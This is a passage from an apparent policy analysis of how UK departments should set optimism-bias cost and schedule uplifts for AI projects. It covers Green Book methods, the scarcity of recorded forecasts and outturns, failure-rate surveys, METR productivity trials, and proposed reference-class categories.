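| 2026 subtraction, value weighted by its 40% chance | £0.4m | £7.6m | £4.2m | £11.8m |

The middle row follows the Treasury's example, which subtracts the whole £30 million without giving a probability. This subtracts too much. The upper bound is essentially an average over past projects, only some of which ran into a given problem, so it includes each risk at its cost multiplied by how often it occurred. Subtracting the full cost would be right only if the risk was certain to happen, in which case it belonged in the base estimate from the start. The HM Treasury Green Book already explains how to multiply a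 cost by its probability to get an expected value. If that value is subtracted instead, the two methods are only £80,000 apart in the example.

The two methods will not usually give such close results. Under the factor shares, work on project intelligence can take no more than £320,000 off the assistant's adjustment, because it supposedly accounted for only 4% of the overruns on past equipment projects. The condition of old files could easily matter more than that to an AI project. For the department's work on the business case, the factor shares give the larger reduction. They take off £864,000 for agreeing with caseworkers what a summary must contain, while subtraction takes off nothing until the department can name the risk it has prevented and put a price on it.

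Subtraction suits an AI project better, provided that officials weight each risk by its probability. It lets them use what they know about their own files and supplier, whereas the factor shares have an uncertain origin and describe other kinds of project. But officials value the prevented risks themselves, with the same fallible judgement that made the uplift necessary. Subtraction also has no built-in limit, so a team that listed enough prevented risks could subtract the entire £8 million. The independent check therefore matters at least as much here as under the 2013 method.

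Neither method protects against counting something twice, which can happen in several ways:

- **Crediting one measure under both methods.** The department's trial scores 0.3 for innovation, which reduces the adjustment by £408,000. If officials also subtract £400,000 for the risk that the model cannot read handwriting, which the same trial dealt with, they have taken £808,000 off for one piece of work.
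- **Adding an ordinary risk to the historical percentage.** As noted earlier, adding the value of a remaining risk makes sense only if past projects did not face it. Late changes to requirements fail that test. Even a supplier's sudden change of model may fail it, because unexpected technological advances are part of the technology factor.
- **Charging separately for delay.** The duration uplift adds almost ten months to the schedule. The team should not add ten months of its own salaries to the £12 million, since past cost overruns included the cost of running late.

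The Treasury's example also adds £10 million of prevention to the base without applying the 66% uplift to it, even though preventive work can overrun too. This omission is minor for the assistant's £200,000, but it would matter more for a project that spent a large part of its budget on trials and testing.

### The economic case and the financial case

In the economic case, HM Treasury has officials adjust for optimism bias before they calculate summary measures such as net present social value (total benefits minus total costs).

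The June 2026 example is hard to reconcile with this. HM Treasury puts £110 million (the base plus the cost of prevention) in the economic case and the remaining £36 million adjustment in the financial case. Taken literally, the example includes the cost of preventing a risk in the economic case but nothing for the remaining optimism. Suppose the assistant has the four original measures in place and benefits of £15 million, ignoring discounting. It costs £4.25 million to build, including the measures, and £3 million to run, so its net value would be £7.75 million. Including the remaining adjustment of £6.25 million reduces that to £1.5 million. Most likely, the example simplifies, and the £36 million should affect both cases. This isn't double counting, because nobody adds the two cases together.

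If the £3 million of running costs has no standard uplift, HM Treasury asks for a switching value, the cost at which the proposal would stop being worthwhile. Here that is £4.5 million, 50% above the estimate, because the benefits are £15 million and the adjusted build cost is £10.5 million. An overrun of 41%, the figure in the outsourcing row, would bring running costs to £4.23 million, just under that level.

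Switching values also show that few proposals would remain worthwhile after a 200% uplift. In HM Treasury's example of the technique, an option's initial investment of £2 million could rise by 29%, to £2.58 million, before the option stopped being worthwhile. The figures include no optimism-bias adjustment, and a 200% uplift would turn the option's net value of £581,000 into a loss of about £3.4 million.

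The duration uplift belongs in the economic case as well. If the assistant takes 24.7 months to deliver instead of 18, its benefits start almost seven months later, and the department keeps paying for its existing way of working until then.

In the financial case, HM Treasury asks officials whether a proposal would still be affordable if its capital costs were higher than expected. The £6.25 million appears here as contingency. Officials exclude general inflation from economic figures and discount them at 3.5% a year, but they include inflation in financial figures and do not discount them. If the whole sum were due in a year and inflation were 2%, it would be about £6.0 million in the economic case and about £6.4 million in the financial case.

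The UK government's Teal Book tells the sponsoring organisation to hold contingency centrally, so the project team normally gets only the £4.25 million, which includes the prevention measures. The department should set out in advance how a team can draw on the contingency and account for it, and should update the amount as estimates become firmer. If cleaning up the old files costs £600,000 more than planned, the project manager has to ask for the extra money and explain the overrun. Holding the contingency centrally also has a practical purpose. Departments receive funding by financial year and need the Treasury's agreement to move it to another year, so if the project's budget included the £6.25 million, money it might never need could go unused while other work lacked funding.

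If a department holds the uplifts for twenty projects in a central reserve, and each uplift is a fair average, the reserve still has to cover the sum of the twenty expected overruns. Pooling the money saves the extra margin that each project would need to survive a bad result alone, since good and bad results partly cancel out. This works less well when several projects depend on the same supplier or model, because a price rise or technical failure would affect them all. Large digital programmes already face this kind of dependence. Digital Health's *Digital NHS faces ‘optimism bias’ risk after past IT failures* reports on the health department's January 2026 impact statement for its ten-year plan, which includes a single patient record for the NHS. The department cited the Green Book's warning about optimism in costs and duration, and also warned of reliance on a single provider that would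 be too expensive to leave.

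## Recording forecasts and outcomes, and what AI records exist

None of the choices that moved the case-reading assistant's budget by millions of pounds drew on results from an AI project. The Treasury prefers departments to use the forecast errors of similar projects instead. To do that, a department needs each project's forecast and outcome figures, recorded so that an analyst can compare them fairly. Keeping such a record costs little, but no UK public body appears to have published both figures for an AI deployment.

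### What one record needs

Suppose another department has already built a similar assistant and offers its figures to the first. A usable record of that invented project would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate, with its date and business case stage | £4.6m to build, January 2024, outline business case |
| Contingency inside the estimate | £0.6m, so the base estimate is £4.0m |
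| Price year | 2023–24 |
| Scope | Integration, data work and testing, for five types of case file; no licences or staff checking |
| Planned dates | Approval in January 2024; all caseworkers using it by July 2025 (18 months) |
| Actual dates | All caseworkers using it in April 2026 (27 months) |
| Outturn, for the same scope | £5.72m as paid; £5.5m in 2023–24 prices |
| Completed, cut back or stopped | Cut back to four types of file; the fifth made up £0.5m of the base estimate |

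An analyst first removes the contingency, which leaves £4 million. The department never delivered the fifth type of file, so its £0.5 million has to come out of the estimate as well. The comparison is then between £3.5 million and £5.5 million, both in 2023–24 prices:

(£5.5m − £3.5m) ÷ £3.5m = 57%

If one field is missing, the analyst will probably use the wrong figure without noticing. In the last row below, the analyst finds only the full business case, which by then had a base estimate of £5 million for all five types of file.

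| Missing field | Calculation | Apparent overrun |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5.5 − 3.5) ÷ 3.5 | 57% |
| Price year | (5.72 − 3.5) ÷ 3.5 | 63% |
| Cut in scope | (5.5 − 4.0) ÷ 4.0 | 38% |
| Contingency | (5.5 − 4.1) ÷ 4.1 | 34% |
| Business case stage | (5.5 − 4.5) ÷ 4.5 | 22% |

An uplift of 57% would add £2.29 million to the first department's £4 million build, and one of 22% would add £0.89 million. The average overrun from a hundred such records would still be too low, because most of the errors make an overrun look smaller. Hidden contingency, a late estimate and an undisclosed cut in scope all have this effect, and only the missing price year makes an overrun look larger.

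Dates need the same care. This project took 27 months instead of 18, an overrun of 50%. If the department had extended the schedule to 26 months partway through and overwritten the original end date, the overrun would appear to be 4%, so the first estimate has to stay in the record however often the team revises it. Someone also has to write it down at approval, or an analyst will have to reconstruct it years later, as the consultants behind the 2002 percentages did.

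The cut in scope is the hardest entry to handle. The analyst could remove the fifth type of file only because the estimate listed its cost separately. Where an estimate gives only a single total, it is most honest to mark the project as cut back and keep it apart from projects that delivered everything. Counting it as a full delivery would reward teams that stay on budget by delivering less.

Benefits also need a forecast and a measured result, as well as a baseline measured before launch. Departments often lack the baseline. PublicTechnology (2025) reported a National Audit Office finding that departments do not understand well enough what their services cost. The main example was a programme to improve the government's 75 most important services.

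### Data on major projects

The UK's largest public source of project data covers the Government Major Projects Portfolio, a list of the government's most complex and risky projects. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), a body within the Treasury, oversees the list and reports on it every year. According to NISTA (2026), it contained 189 projects in March 2026, with a combined whole-life cost of £924.2 billion. Only 22 were information and communications technology projects, and there is no category for AI. An AI tool inside a larger reform, such as one of the benefits system, would probably be counted as part of a "government transformation" project, without a separate figure for its cost.

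Each project has a green, amber or red rating for how likely it is to meet its objectives on time and on budget. The rating is a judgement made at one moment about the future, usually by the official in charge of the project, unless NISTA has reviewed or supported the project in the previous six months. An amber rating cannot be converted into a percentage overrun.

Departments publish more detail on each project, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) file for March 2024 suggests that this detail is not enough to compare forecasts with outcomes. The file covers six projects, none of them an AI deployment (the closest is a Met Office supercomputer). It gives only the latest approved planned dates and the current baseline for whole-life cost. It doesn't state the business case stage or price year for that baseline, and it has no column for outturn.

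Its yearly figures could badly mislead someone looking for overruns, because a delayed project can look like one that is saving money. The Met Office programme had a baseline of £100.9 million for 2023–24 and a forecast of £47.5 million, a variance of −53%. DSIT attributed this to "substantial supplier delays", which had pushed payments into later years. Two other projects, for rural broadband and rural mobile coverage, had variances of −65% and −76%, also because work had been delayed.

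The broadband programme, Project Gigabit, also shows how revising a baseline can change the recorded overrun. Its whole-life baseline rose from £5,112 million to £5,404 million in a year. If the final cost came to exactly £5,404 million, an analyst with only the newer file would record no overrun, while one with both files would record an overrun of 5.7% against the earlier baseline. Over the same year the expected benefits fell from £13.5 billion to £8.2 billion, mainly because the programme would reach about 650,000 fewer premises. Both cost figures are hard to interpret without a record of that change in scope.

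An analyst could recover some of the lost history by matching projects across the annual files by identification number and using each project's first baseline as its original estimate. But projects join the portfolio at different stages, and the last file before a project leaves contains a forecast, because projects rarely leave at the end of delivery. NISTA also converted every figure to real terms for the first time in its 2025–26 report and warned that earlier years are not directly comparable. The previous year's total was £996.3 billion for 213 projects, and subtracting one year's total from the other would combine the effect of departing projects with the change in price basis.

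The portfolio's coverage is shrinking. From April 2026 a project normally needs a whole-life cost above £1 billion to join, and NISTA's *Government Major Projects Portfolio* (2026) lists 81 projects. A £7 million assistant was unlikely to qualify even before this change. According to NISTA's *Government refocuses major projects to boost delivery of national priorities*, the authority expects other projects that need Treasury approval to share their data with it. This might eventually produce records of mid-sized AI projects, but it would not cover an assistant that a department can approve by itself.

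### Audits and transparency records

Public auditors have looked at AI directly, but they have mostly counted how much of it there is. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reports a survey of 87 public bodies, 37% of which had deployed AI, in 74 use cases altogether. These counts do not show what the deployments cost. The report does include one forecast, of £101 million over the five years to 2028–29, for the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools. That figure covers the whole team rather than a single deployment. The team has since become part of the new Government Digital Service, so its actual spending may be hard to separate from other spending.

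A year later, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for the House of Commons, published *Use of AI in Government* (2025). It found little evidence of successful adoption at scale and no systematic way of bringing together what departments learned from their pilots. It recommended that DSIT set one up. Officials told the committee about case studies, communities of practitioners and a planned "AI Knowledge Hub". These may well help teams avoid each other's mistakes, but a case study can't help set an uplift unless it records both an estimate and an outturn.

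The committee also reported that 21 of the government's 72 highest-risk old computer systems still lacked money for repairs. This matters for the scope field because if one department charges the repair of an old case system to its AI project and another pays for it separately, their overruns will differ for reasons unrelated to AI.

More recent guidance from the National Audit Office (2026) gives audit committees questions to ask about planning, deploying and scaling AI. It contains no project results, but an audit committee that asked for the eight fields above would soon collect some.

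The closest thing to a public register of government AI is a collection of algorithmic transparency records. Public bodies publish one for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. When an MP asked in early 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, the minister Ian Murray described these records in reply, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). There were 33 records in January 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports 125 by April 2026, after the government had made them compulsory for central departments and their arm's-length bodies. Tesseract's undated *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counts 136 records from 73 bodies and may be more recent.

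Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), teams describe the tool, its supplier, the type of procurement, the model and its performance, the data, the human checks and the risks. The standard appears to have no field for a cost estimate, an outturn or a planned launch date, but it does have one for benefits. In its invented example, a council expects an algorithm for allocating school places to save four weeks' work by five full-time staff. A real entry of that kind would be a forecast that someone could later check, but teams are not asked to record the measured saving.

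Across these sources, the number of AI deployments with both an estimate and an outturn is zero:

| Source | What it covers | Estimate | Outturn | AI deployments with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISTA annual report, 2025–26 | 189 major projects | Totals by category | None | 0 |
| DSIT project data, March 2024 | 6 major projects | Current baseline only | None | 0 |
| National Audit Office survey, 2024 | 74 AI use cases | None for individual cases | None | 0 |
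| Transparency records, 2026 | 125 to 136 algorithmic tools | None | None | 0 |

Individual departments probably hold some of the missing figures in their finance systems and project files. They could use these figures to set their own uplifts, but other departments cannot use them without access.

### The drive to evaluate major projects

The government has spent the past two years trying to get better evidence from its major projects. In 2019, only 8% of spending on the portfolio had suitable plans for evaluating its impact, according to the Evaluation Task Force, the unit that promotes evaluation across government. Its April 2025 review found good-quality evaluation plans for 34% of projects. By value, the share was about 45%, because projects without good plans accounted for £456 billion of the £834 billion total. That is a large improvement, but these figures cover plans and don't show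 how many evaluations have produced results.

Because of the review, major projects must now publish their business cases and log their evaluations in a public registry, according to the UK government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026). The officials in charge report every quarter on whether they are meeting these requirements. The task force will publish its next full review by March 2028.

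Published business cases are the most promising source for setting an uplift, but departments have released very few until now. The University of Birmingham's *The Green Book 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new Treasury directory, to which departments must upload a business case within four months of its approval. Each business case would provide a dated estimate at a known stage, and probably the scope and price year too. It would not include an outturn, and a project approved in 2026 is unlikely to have a final one for a year or two.

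Evaluations will not necessarily fill that gap. An impact evaluation estimates what a project changed, for example whether caseworkers made faster or better decisions. An evaluator can do this well without comparing the project's cost with the estimate in the first business case. The new duties should therefore improve the evidence on benefits, for which the Treasury's table gives no percentage, sooner than the evidence on overruns.

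The Civil Service blog's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) reports that the government's evaluation manual now recommends pre-registration, in which evaluators publish what they will measure, and how, before they have the results. This protects a benefits forecast from being changed afterwards, as a dated estimate does for a cost forecast. For example, a team that expected the assistant to halve reading time couldn't later claim that its main aim had been to make caseworkers happier.

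### Failure rates from company surveys

Without cost records, people who want a number for AI projects tend to quote a failure rate. Three especially common claims are that more than 80% of AI projects fail, that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI, and that 42% of companies have abandoned most of their AI initiatives.

The estimate that 80% of AI projects fail spread widely through a report from RAND, an American research institute. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* (Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry, 2024) mentioned the figure as an existing estimate and did not measure it. Its own evidence came from interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why projects go wrong. Failure covered both technical and commercial disappointments, as the people involved saw them. Interviews like these can identify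 causes, such as a misunderstanding about which problem the system should solve, but they cannot establish a failure rate. The interviews also predate most of today's AI deployments.

The 95% comes from Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *The GenAI Divide* (2025), Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives. *The GenAI Divide* found that 60% of organisations had investigated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had implemented one successfully. It counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The 95% therefore includes every organisation that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, a quarter succeeded,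 so the failure rate among pilots was 75%. The survey is also limited by its unusual sample of conference attendees, and executives' remarks are a weak measure of profit.

The 42% figure comes from a 2025 S&P Global Market Intelligence survey of about 1,000 people in IT and business roles in North America and Europe. It is the share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. A company that dropped its only experiment counts the same as one that dropped sixty projects out of a hundred. The rise could reflect worse projects, but it could equally reflect companies trying many more things and dropping most of them quickly.

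Dropping a pilot is sometimes the right result. An official told the Public Accounts Committee that "you want to run pilots, work out what works and then scale them", which means some pilots have to stop. If the department's £100,000 trial on closed cases showed that a model could not read handwritten letters, it would have saved most of £4 million, but the S&P survey would count it as an abandoned initiative.

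Even a perfectly accurate failure rate would not provide an uplift, because it doesn't measure how far projects overrun. For example, two groups might each contain 100 projects, with every project estimated at £1 million. In the first group, 42 projects stop after spending £200,000 each and the other 58 finish on budget, so the failure rate is 42% and no finished project overruns. In the second, five projects stop and the other 95 finish at £2 million each, so the failure rate is 5% and the finished projects overrun by 100%. Using the failure rate as the uplift would add 42% to the first group's budgets, which needed no increase, and only 5% to the second group's, which needed to double.

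A failure rate is useful for planning a whole programme. The first group spent £66.4 million and got 58 working systems, or about £1.14 million for each. An organisation that wanted 58 systems would have to budget about 14% more than their combined estimates to pay for the failed attempts. But that calculation requires the amount spent on each stopped project, which is not given with any of the three figures. Similarly, of the 42 major projects that left the portfolio in 2025–26, 26 had reported delivery against their objectives and seven had closed early, but NISTA's report does not give the final cost of either group.

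### Forecasts that someone checked

The best evidence on AI forecasts concerns benefits. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked software developers to predict how much time AI would save them, then measured the actual effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes how 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large software projects they knew well. The developers defined each task before METR decided at random whether they could use AI on it, so they could not change the task to suit the tool.

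Before this random assignment, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them about 20%.

A project record would show that a task taking 100 minutes without AI was forecast to take 76 minutes with it but took 119, an overrun of 57%. Measured as a benefit, the forecast was a saving of 24 minutes and the result was a loss of 19. The Government Digital Service's 54% cut to benefits would have reduced the forecast saving to 11 minutes, but no cut of less than 100% can turn a forecast saving into a loss. To guard against this kind of error, a department needs a trial, or at least a test of whether its proposal would still make sense with no benefit.

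Applying the 57% to other AI projects would be a mistake, because the trial covered only short programming tasks done by developers who were experts in their own code. Only 16 people did the 246 tasks, and they all did the same kind of work with tools from early 2025, so in a reference class of AI deployments the whole trial is closer to one observation than to 246.

METR's follow-up had a different result. In February, METR (2026) reported that returning developers from the first trial now finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because some developers declined to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. In a separate progress report, METR (2026) concluded that newer models speed developers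 up materially and that its original trial design had become unreliable.

If the returning developers had again forecast a saving of 24%, their shortfall would have been about six percentage points, compared with 43 in the first trial. A correction based on the 2025 result would have been far too pessimistic within about a year. Part of the difference may be due to who agreed to take part, which is why METR is redesigning the study.

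METR (2026) also published a survey in May. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR could ask the same people again next spring and compare their answers with the forecast, but those answers would still be opinions. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. METR's early look at respondents' public work also suggested that some of the highest figures were too high.

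UK departments have run larger trials of AI assistants with weaker measurement. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), about 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's assistant for three months at the end of 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That figure deserves some suspicion because it is self-reported, and developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI had affected their speed on work they had just finished by roughly 40 percentage points. The Department for Business and Trade ran a pilot with 1,000 licences over the same months. Its *Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) combined staff reports with observed tasks and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

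These evaluations also measured an outcome without comparing it with an earlier forecast. A department could still use them to check its own business case. If it assumed an assistant would save 45 minutes a day, the reported 26 minutes would be a good reason to lower that assumption. But the difference between those two numbers compares one project's forecast with another's outcome, and an uplift has to be based on forecasts and outcomes from the same project.

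None of this directly helps estimate build costs or delays. The developers METR studied already had their tools, and a trial of an off-the-shelf assistant involves little integration. No published forecast error exists for connecting a model to an old case system, which is the most expensive part of the case-reading assistant.

### Projects that go missing

Even if departments began to publish their records, the average overrun would depend on which projects they included. In a hypothetical set of ten AI projects, five succeeded and overran by 20% each, three produced disappointing systems and overran by 80% each, and two were stopped after spending 150% more than their estimates.

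The average overrun is 20% if figures are published only for the successful projects, 43% if they are published for every finished project, and 64% if the stopped projects are also included at what they had spent so far. The average more than triples because more projects are counted, not because they were run differently. Even 64% is too low, because finishing the stopped projects would have cost more.

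Published case studies favour successful projects, because a team whose tool had failed would be unlikely to write one. The Government Analysis Function's *Unlocking the potential of major projects' data* is a typical official example. It describes a new system for sharing project data, which has grown from 650 users to 7,000 and brings "significant direct savings" compared with the old one, and Scout, an AI tool that looks for early problems in project documents and has been trialled in 11 reviews. It doesn't give the actual or expected cost of either, or the size of the savings. The data-sharing system may be excellent value, but without these figures an analyst can't add it to a reference class.

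Stopped projects can also be missing because the transparency standard does not expect departments to publish a record for a tool that never reaches a pilot or deployment. Those that are recorded can make the average overrun look too low. A team that gives up after spending £1 million of a £4 million budget will appear 75% under budget unless the record shows that it stopped.

Some selection effects make AI look worse than it is. Auditors and journalists tend to cover expensive failures, so a collection built from audit reports would probably exaggerate overruns. In METR's follow-up, the missing developers and tasks seem to have been the ones where AI helped most. An analyst therefore cannot assume that the real figure is worse than the published one and just add a margin. The analyst needs a list of every project that started, including those with no available result.

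Suppliers hold much of the remaining information. Under a fixed-price contract, a company that needs twice the expected hours to connect a model to a case system may absorb the loss, and the department's outturn will match its estimate. The department's record will accurately show what it paid but will be a poor guide to what the work costs, and the next supplier, having heard about the overrun, may charge double. DSIT also withheld everything except the name, department and category of one of the six projects in its file, on grounds of commercial interest. The transparency standard advises teams to ask a reluctant supplier for technical details and to explain why they matter, but teams have little leverage once the contract is signed.

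A department has much more leverage before it signs a contract, when it could require the supplier to report hours worked, changes in scope and the amount of text the model processes, broken down as in the estimate. The growing number of subscription contracts makes this more urgent, because an annual fee can combine integration, model use and support in one price. For running costs, the record needs to include the volume of work as well as the bill, since a bill can exceed its budget simply because caseworkers used the assistant more than expected.

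The transparency records could be a starting point for a full list, and they take little work to produce. The UK government estimates that a team needs three to five hours to write one once it has the information. It encourages teams to begin during design, when the first cost estimate is still at hand, and tells departments to keep records of tools not yet deployed but not to publish them. If departments added the cost estimate, the actual cost and the date of any decision to stop, these unpublished records would include many of the failed projects that never appear in public. Departments could then share the figures with each other under the same commercial restrictions that apply to their contracts.

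## Deciding which AI deployments belong in one category

Even with a full set of records, the department planning the case-reading assistant could not work out how much to add to its budget until someone decided which recorded projects resemble the assistant. An average over everything called AI would combine a purchase of a few hundred licences with software that reads chest scans, while a category narrow enough to match the assistant exactly might contain no finished projects.

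### How the existing types divide projects

For technology, HM Treasury separates building a system (equipment/development) from paying someone else to run it (outsourcing). It also divides buildings and civil engineering projects into standard and non-standard. A project is non-standard if it is innovative, has mostly unique characteristics, or is highly complex or difficult to build. The upper-bound uplift for capital cost is 51% for a non-standard building and 24% for a standard one. Equipment/development has no such division, so a routine database upgrade and the first AI system of its kind both start at 200%.

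When Mott MacDonald regrouped its projects from sectors into types, it classed Belmarsh Prison as a standard building and Bullingdon Prison as a non-standard one. Grouping projects by how they go wrong rather than by who owns them was a sound principle, but the sample was too small to test it for technology projects. The three privately financed outsourcing contracts overran by 8% on average and the one traditional contract by 41%. The consultants measured the two figures differently, so nobody can tell whether those four contracts belong in one category.

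### What makes a category useful

A category has to pass four tests before it can support an uplift:

- Officials can place a project in it at approval, using facts they have by then. "Projects whose supplier changed the model halfway" fails, however well it would explain past overruns.
- Its members have similar forecast errors. They need not use similar technology.
- It contains enough finished projects. Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, a study for the Department for Transport, treated fewer than 20 as too few.
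- A sponsor cannot easily move a project across its boundary to get a lower uplift.

The same study shows how hard it is to satisfy all four. Oxford Global Projects examined 5,294 completed Network Rail projects and found that most were maintenance and enhancement work, with a median size of £650,000. It sensibly kept them apart from new railways and suggested a base cost of £7 million as the dividing line. Officials can apply that line easily, but a sponsor with a £7.2 million estimate can get under it by trimming the estimate. A boundary based on what a system does, such as whether it exchanges data with an existing case system, is harder for a sponsor to get around.

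The second and third tests also conflict. Narrower categories usually contain more similar projects, but fewer of them.

### Five candidate categories

The categories below are a proposal and have no official standing.

| Candidate category | What puts a project in it | A real deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Bought assistant licences | Staff use a finished product with little or no connection to the organisation's systems | Uber's use of Claude Code, a programming assistant |
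| Configured product | A model answers from the organisation's own documents | New York City's MyCity chatbot |
| Bespoke system joined to old systems | New software exchanges data with existing systems | The MyCity portal, which contains the chatbot |
| Error endangers people or rights | A mistake could injure someone or cost them something they are entitled to | AI for chest scans in the English NHS |
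| Agents | The system takes actions that nobody approves one by one | An IT support agent at Australia's Fair Work Commission |

Bought licences involve almost nothing to build, so any overrun comes mainly from use. Fortune (2026) cited reports that Uber had spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after encouraging use with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by how much they used the tools. At that pace a year's use would cost three times the budget, an overrun of 200%, which matches the Treasury's figure for equipment only by coincidence. A later Fortune article (2026) reported that Uber had since cut its cost per token, the unit of text by which many suppliers charge, so the final overrun may be much smaller. A department that pays by use has to forecast how much its staff will use the tools, whereas one that pays a fixed price per user can forecast its bill from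 its headcount.

With a configured product, the team may spend the most after the software works, on making its answers reliable. The MyCity chatbot answered questions about running a business in New York, and journalists found it telling businesses to break the law. The Markup (2026) reported that building the chatbot's foundations had cost nearly $600,000, that the cost of maintaining it was unclear, and that Mayor Mamdani planned to shut it down. There is no original estimate to compare with the $600,000.

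The British government developed a similar product itself, the chatbot GOV.UK Chat. It searches official content and has a language model write an answer from what it finds (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the tool reached the app after two and a half years of development and trials, during which the team moved from the technology behind ChatGPT to Claude. Changing models normally means testing the answers again, which is a plausible cause of delay.

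Old software is the most obvious possible cause of overruns in bespoke systems, but the best-known example, New York City's MyCity portal, is poor evidence for this. The portal was supposed to let New Yorkers apply for city benefits and services in one place. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the city had spent more than $100 million over four years, using about 50 vendors, and that much of the portal still sent people to existing websites. The technology office had paid a contractor $2.5 million under contracts that called for project plans and cost estimates, but it could not show the auditors that it had received any. The office disputed the findings and said it had never intended the contractor to provide a final plan. Without an original estimate, the portal cannot be included in any reference class.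 Its AI chatbot reportedly cost $600,000, less than 1% of the spending, so the portal's problems are weak evidence about AI.

The NHS provides better evidence on old systems and on uses where mistakes are dangerous. In July 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million programme to introduce AI for chest scans in 66 hospital trusts, grouped into 12 networks. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) compares the plan with what happened. The networks were due to agree contracts by November 2023, four months after the launch. The three networks it studied most closely took 8, 10 and 14 months, overruns of 100%, 150% and 250%. Clinical use was due to begin in December 2023, and by June 2025 the tools were running in 43 of the 66 trusts.

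These are rare public examples of planned and actual dates for an AI deployment, and they come from academic evaluators rather than a project's own records. All the trusts shared one national timetable, so they don't count as 66 independent observations. The dates also show why a category needs a stated measure. The Treasury's duration uplift covers only the time after contract award, so it would have missed the whole delay in signing contracts.

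Ramsay and colleagues found that suppliers often had to repeat the integration in each trust because trusts used different imaging systems. One network avoided this because it had already standardised its systems. Trusts also ran separate approvals for patient safety and data protection, and many would not accept another trust's forms. Of these sources of delay, only the safety approvals depend directly on how dangerous a mistake would be. The number of organisations that must connect and approve a system may therefore predict delay better than the danger of a mistake does. Mott MacDonald suspected something similar in 2002, when it noted that each extra site could bring different technical requirements. A second phase of the evaluation, described in *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, covers costs, which could be compared with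 the original estimates if someone finds them.

Agents have the weakest record. iTnews' *How the Fair Work Commission safely deployed Agentic AI in weeks* describes an IT support agent with more than 30 skills at Australia's workplace tribunal. The article is promotional, so its claim of a very quick deployment should carry little weight.

Agent projects could plausibly overrun their testing budgets. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that thoroughly testing systems that take many steps costs far more than testing single answers, and is too expensive for most organisations that deploy them. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use. They found that 74% of the agents depended mainly on people to evaluate them, and that reliability was the developers'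 biggest challenge. A team that budgets for automated tests and then needs experts to read the results will overspend. However, neither source compares an agent's actual cost with its estimated cost.

Very independent agents may also be too rare to form a category. In the same survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, although the data are from 2025 and agents may well work for longer now. The boundary is easy enough to draw. In an example from the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a semi-autonomous system drafts a meeting invitation for someone to approve, while a highly autonomous one schedules the meeting under permissions it already has. A department could list those permissions in the business case.

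A project can change category after approval. Biometric Update reports that the Government Digital Service wants GOV.UK Chat to progress from giving answers to performing actions. The original estimate should stay in the category that fitted it at approval, and the new actions should have their own estimate, so that a change in scope isn't mistaken for a forecast error.

The five candidates overlap, because three describe how an organisation obtains a system and two describe what the system does. The case-reading assistant, for example, has to exchange data with an old case system, and a bad summary could cost a claimant money. Departments should therefore start with three categories (licences, configured products and bespoke systems) and record autonomy and danger as yes-or-no marks. Splitting each category by both marks would create 12 categories, which at 20 projects each would need 240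 finished projects instead of 60. Recording the marks would still let analysts check later whether autonomy and danger matter.

### Testing a boundary

Oxford Global Projects made this kind of check for transport, mainly with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the overruns from smallest to largest and tests whether one group's ranks are higher than chance would explain. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both groups came from the same population. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

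| Comparison | Result for cost overruns | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges and tunnels | p = 0.40 | Pool |
| UK and foreign roads | p = 0.08 on the main test, 0.001 or less on three others | Separate |
| UK and foreign bridges and tunnels | p = 0.09 | Pool |

Bridges and tunnels did not differ significantly in delays or benefits either, so they share one class. The test used 94 bridges and 75 tunnels, or 169 projects, but the pooled cost class has 117. For roads, Oxford Global Projects recommended UK figures for costs and benefits and international figures for delays. The tests disagree on road costs, which is odd because one of the three others, the Kruskal–Wallis test, is nearly the same calculation as the Wilcoxon test when there are only two groups. The boundary between UK and international road costs is less secure than the smallest p-value suggests.

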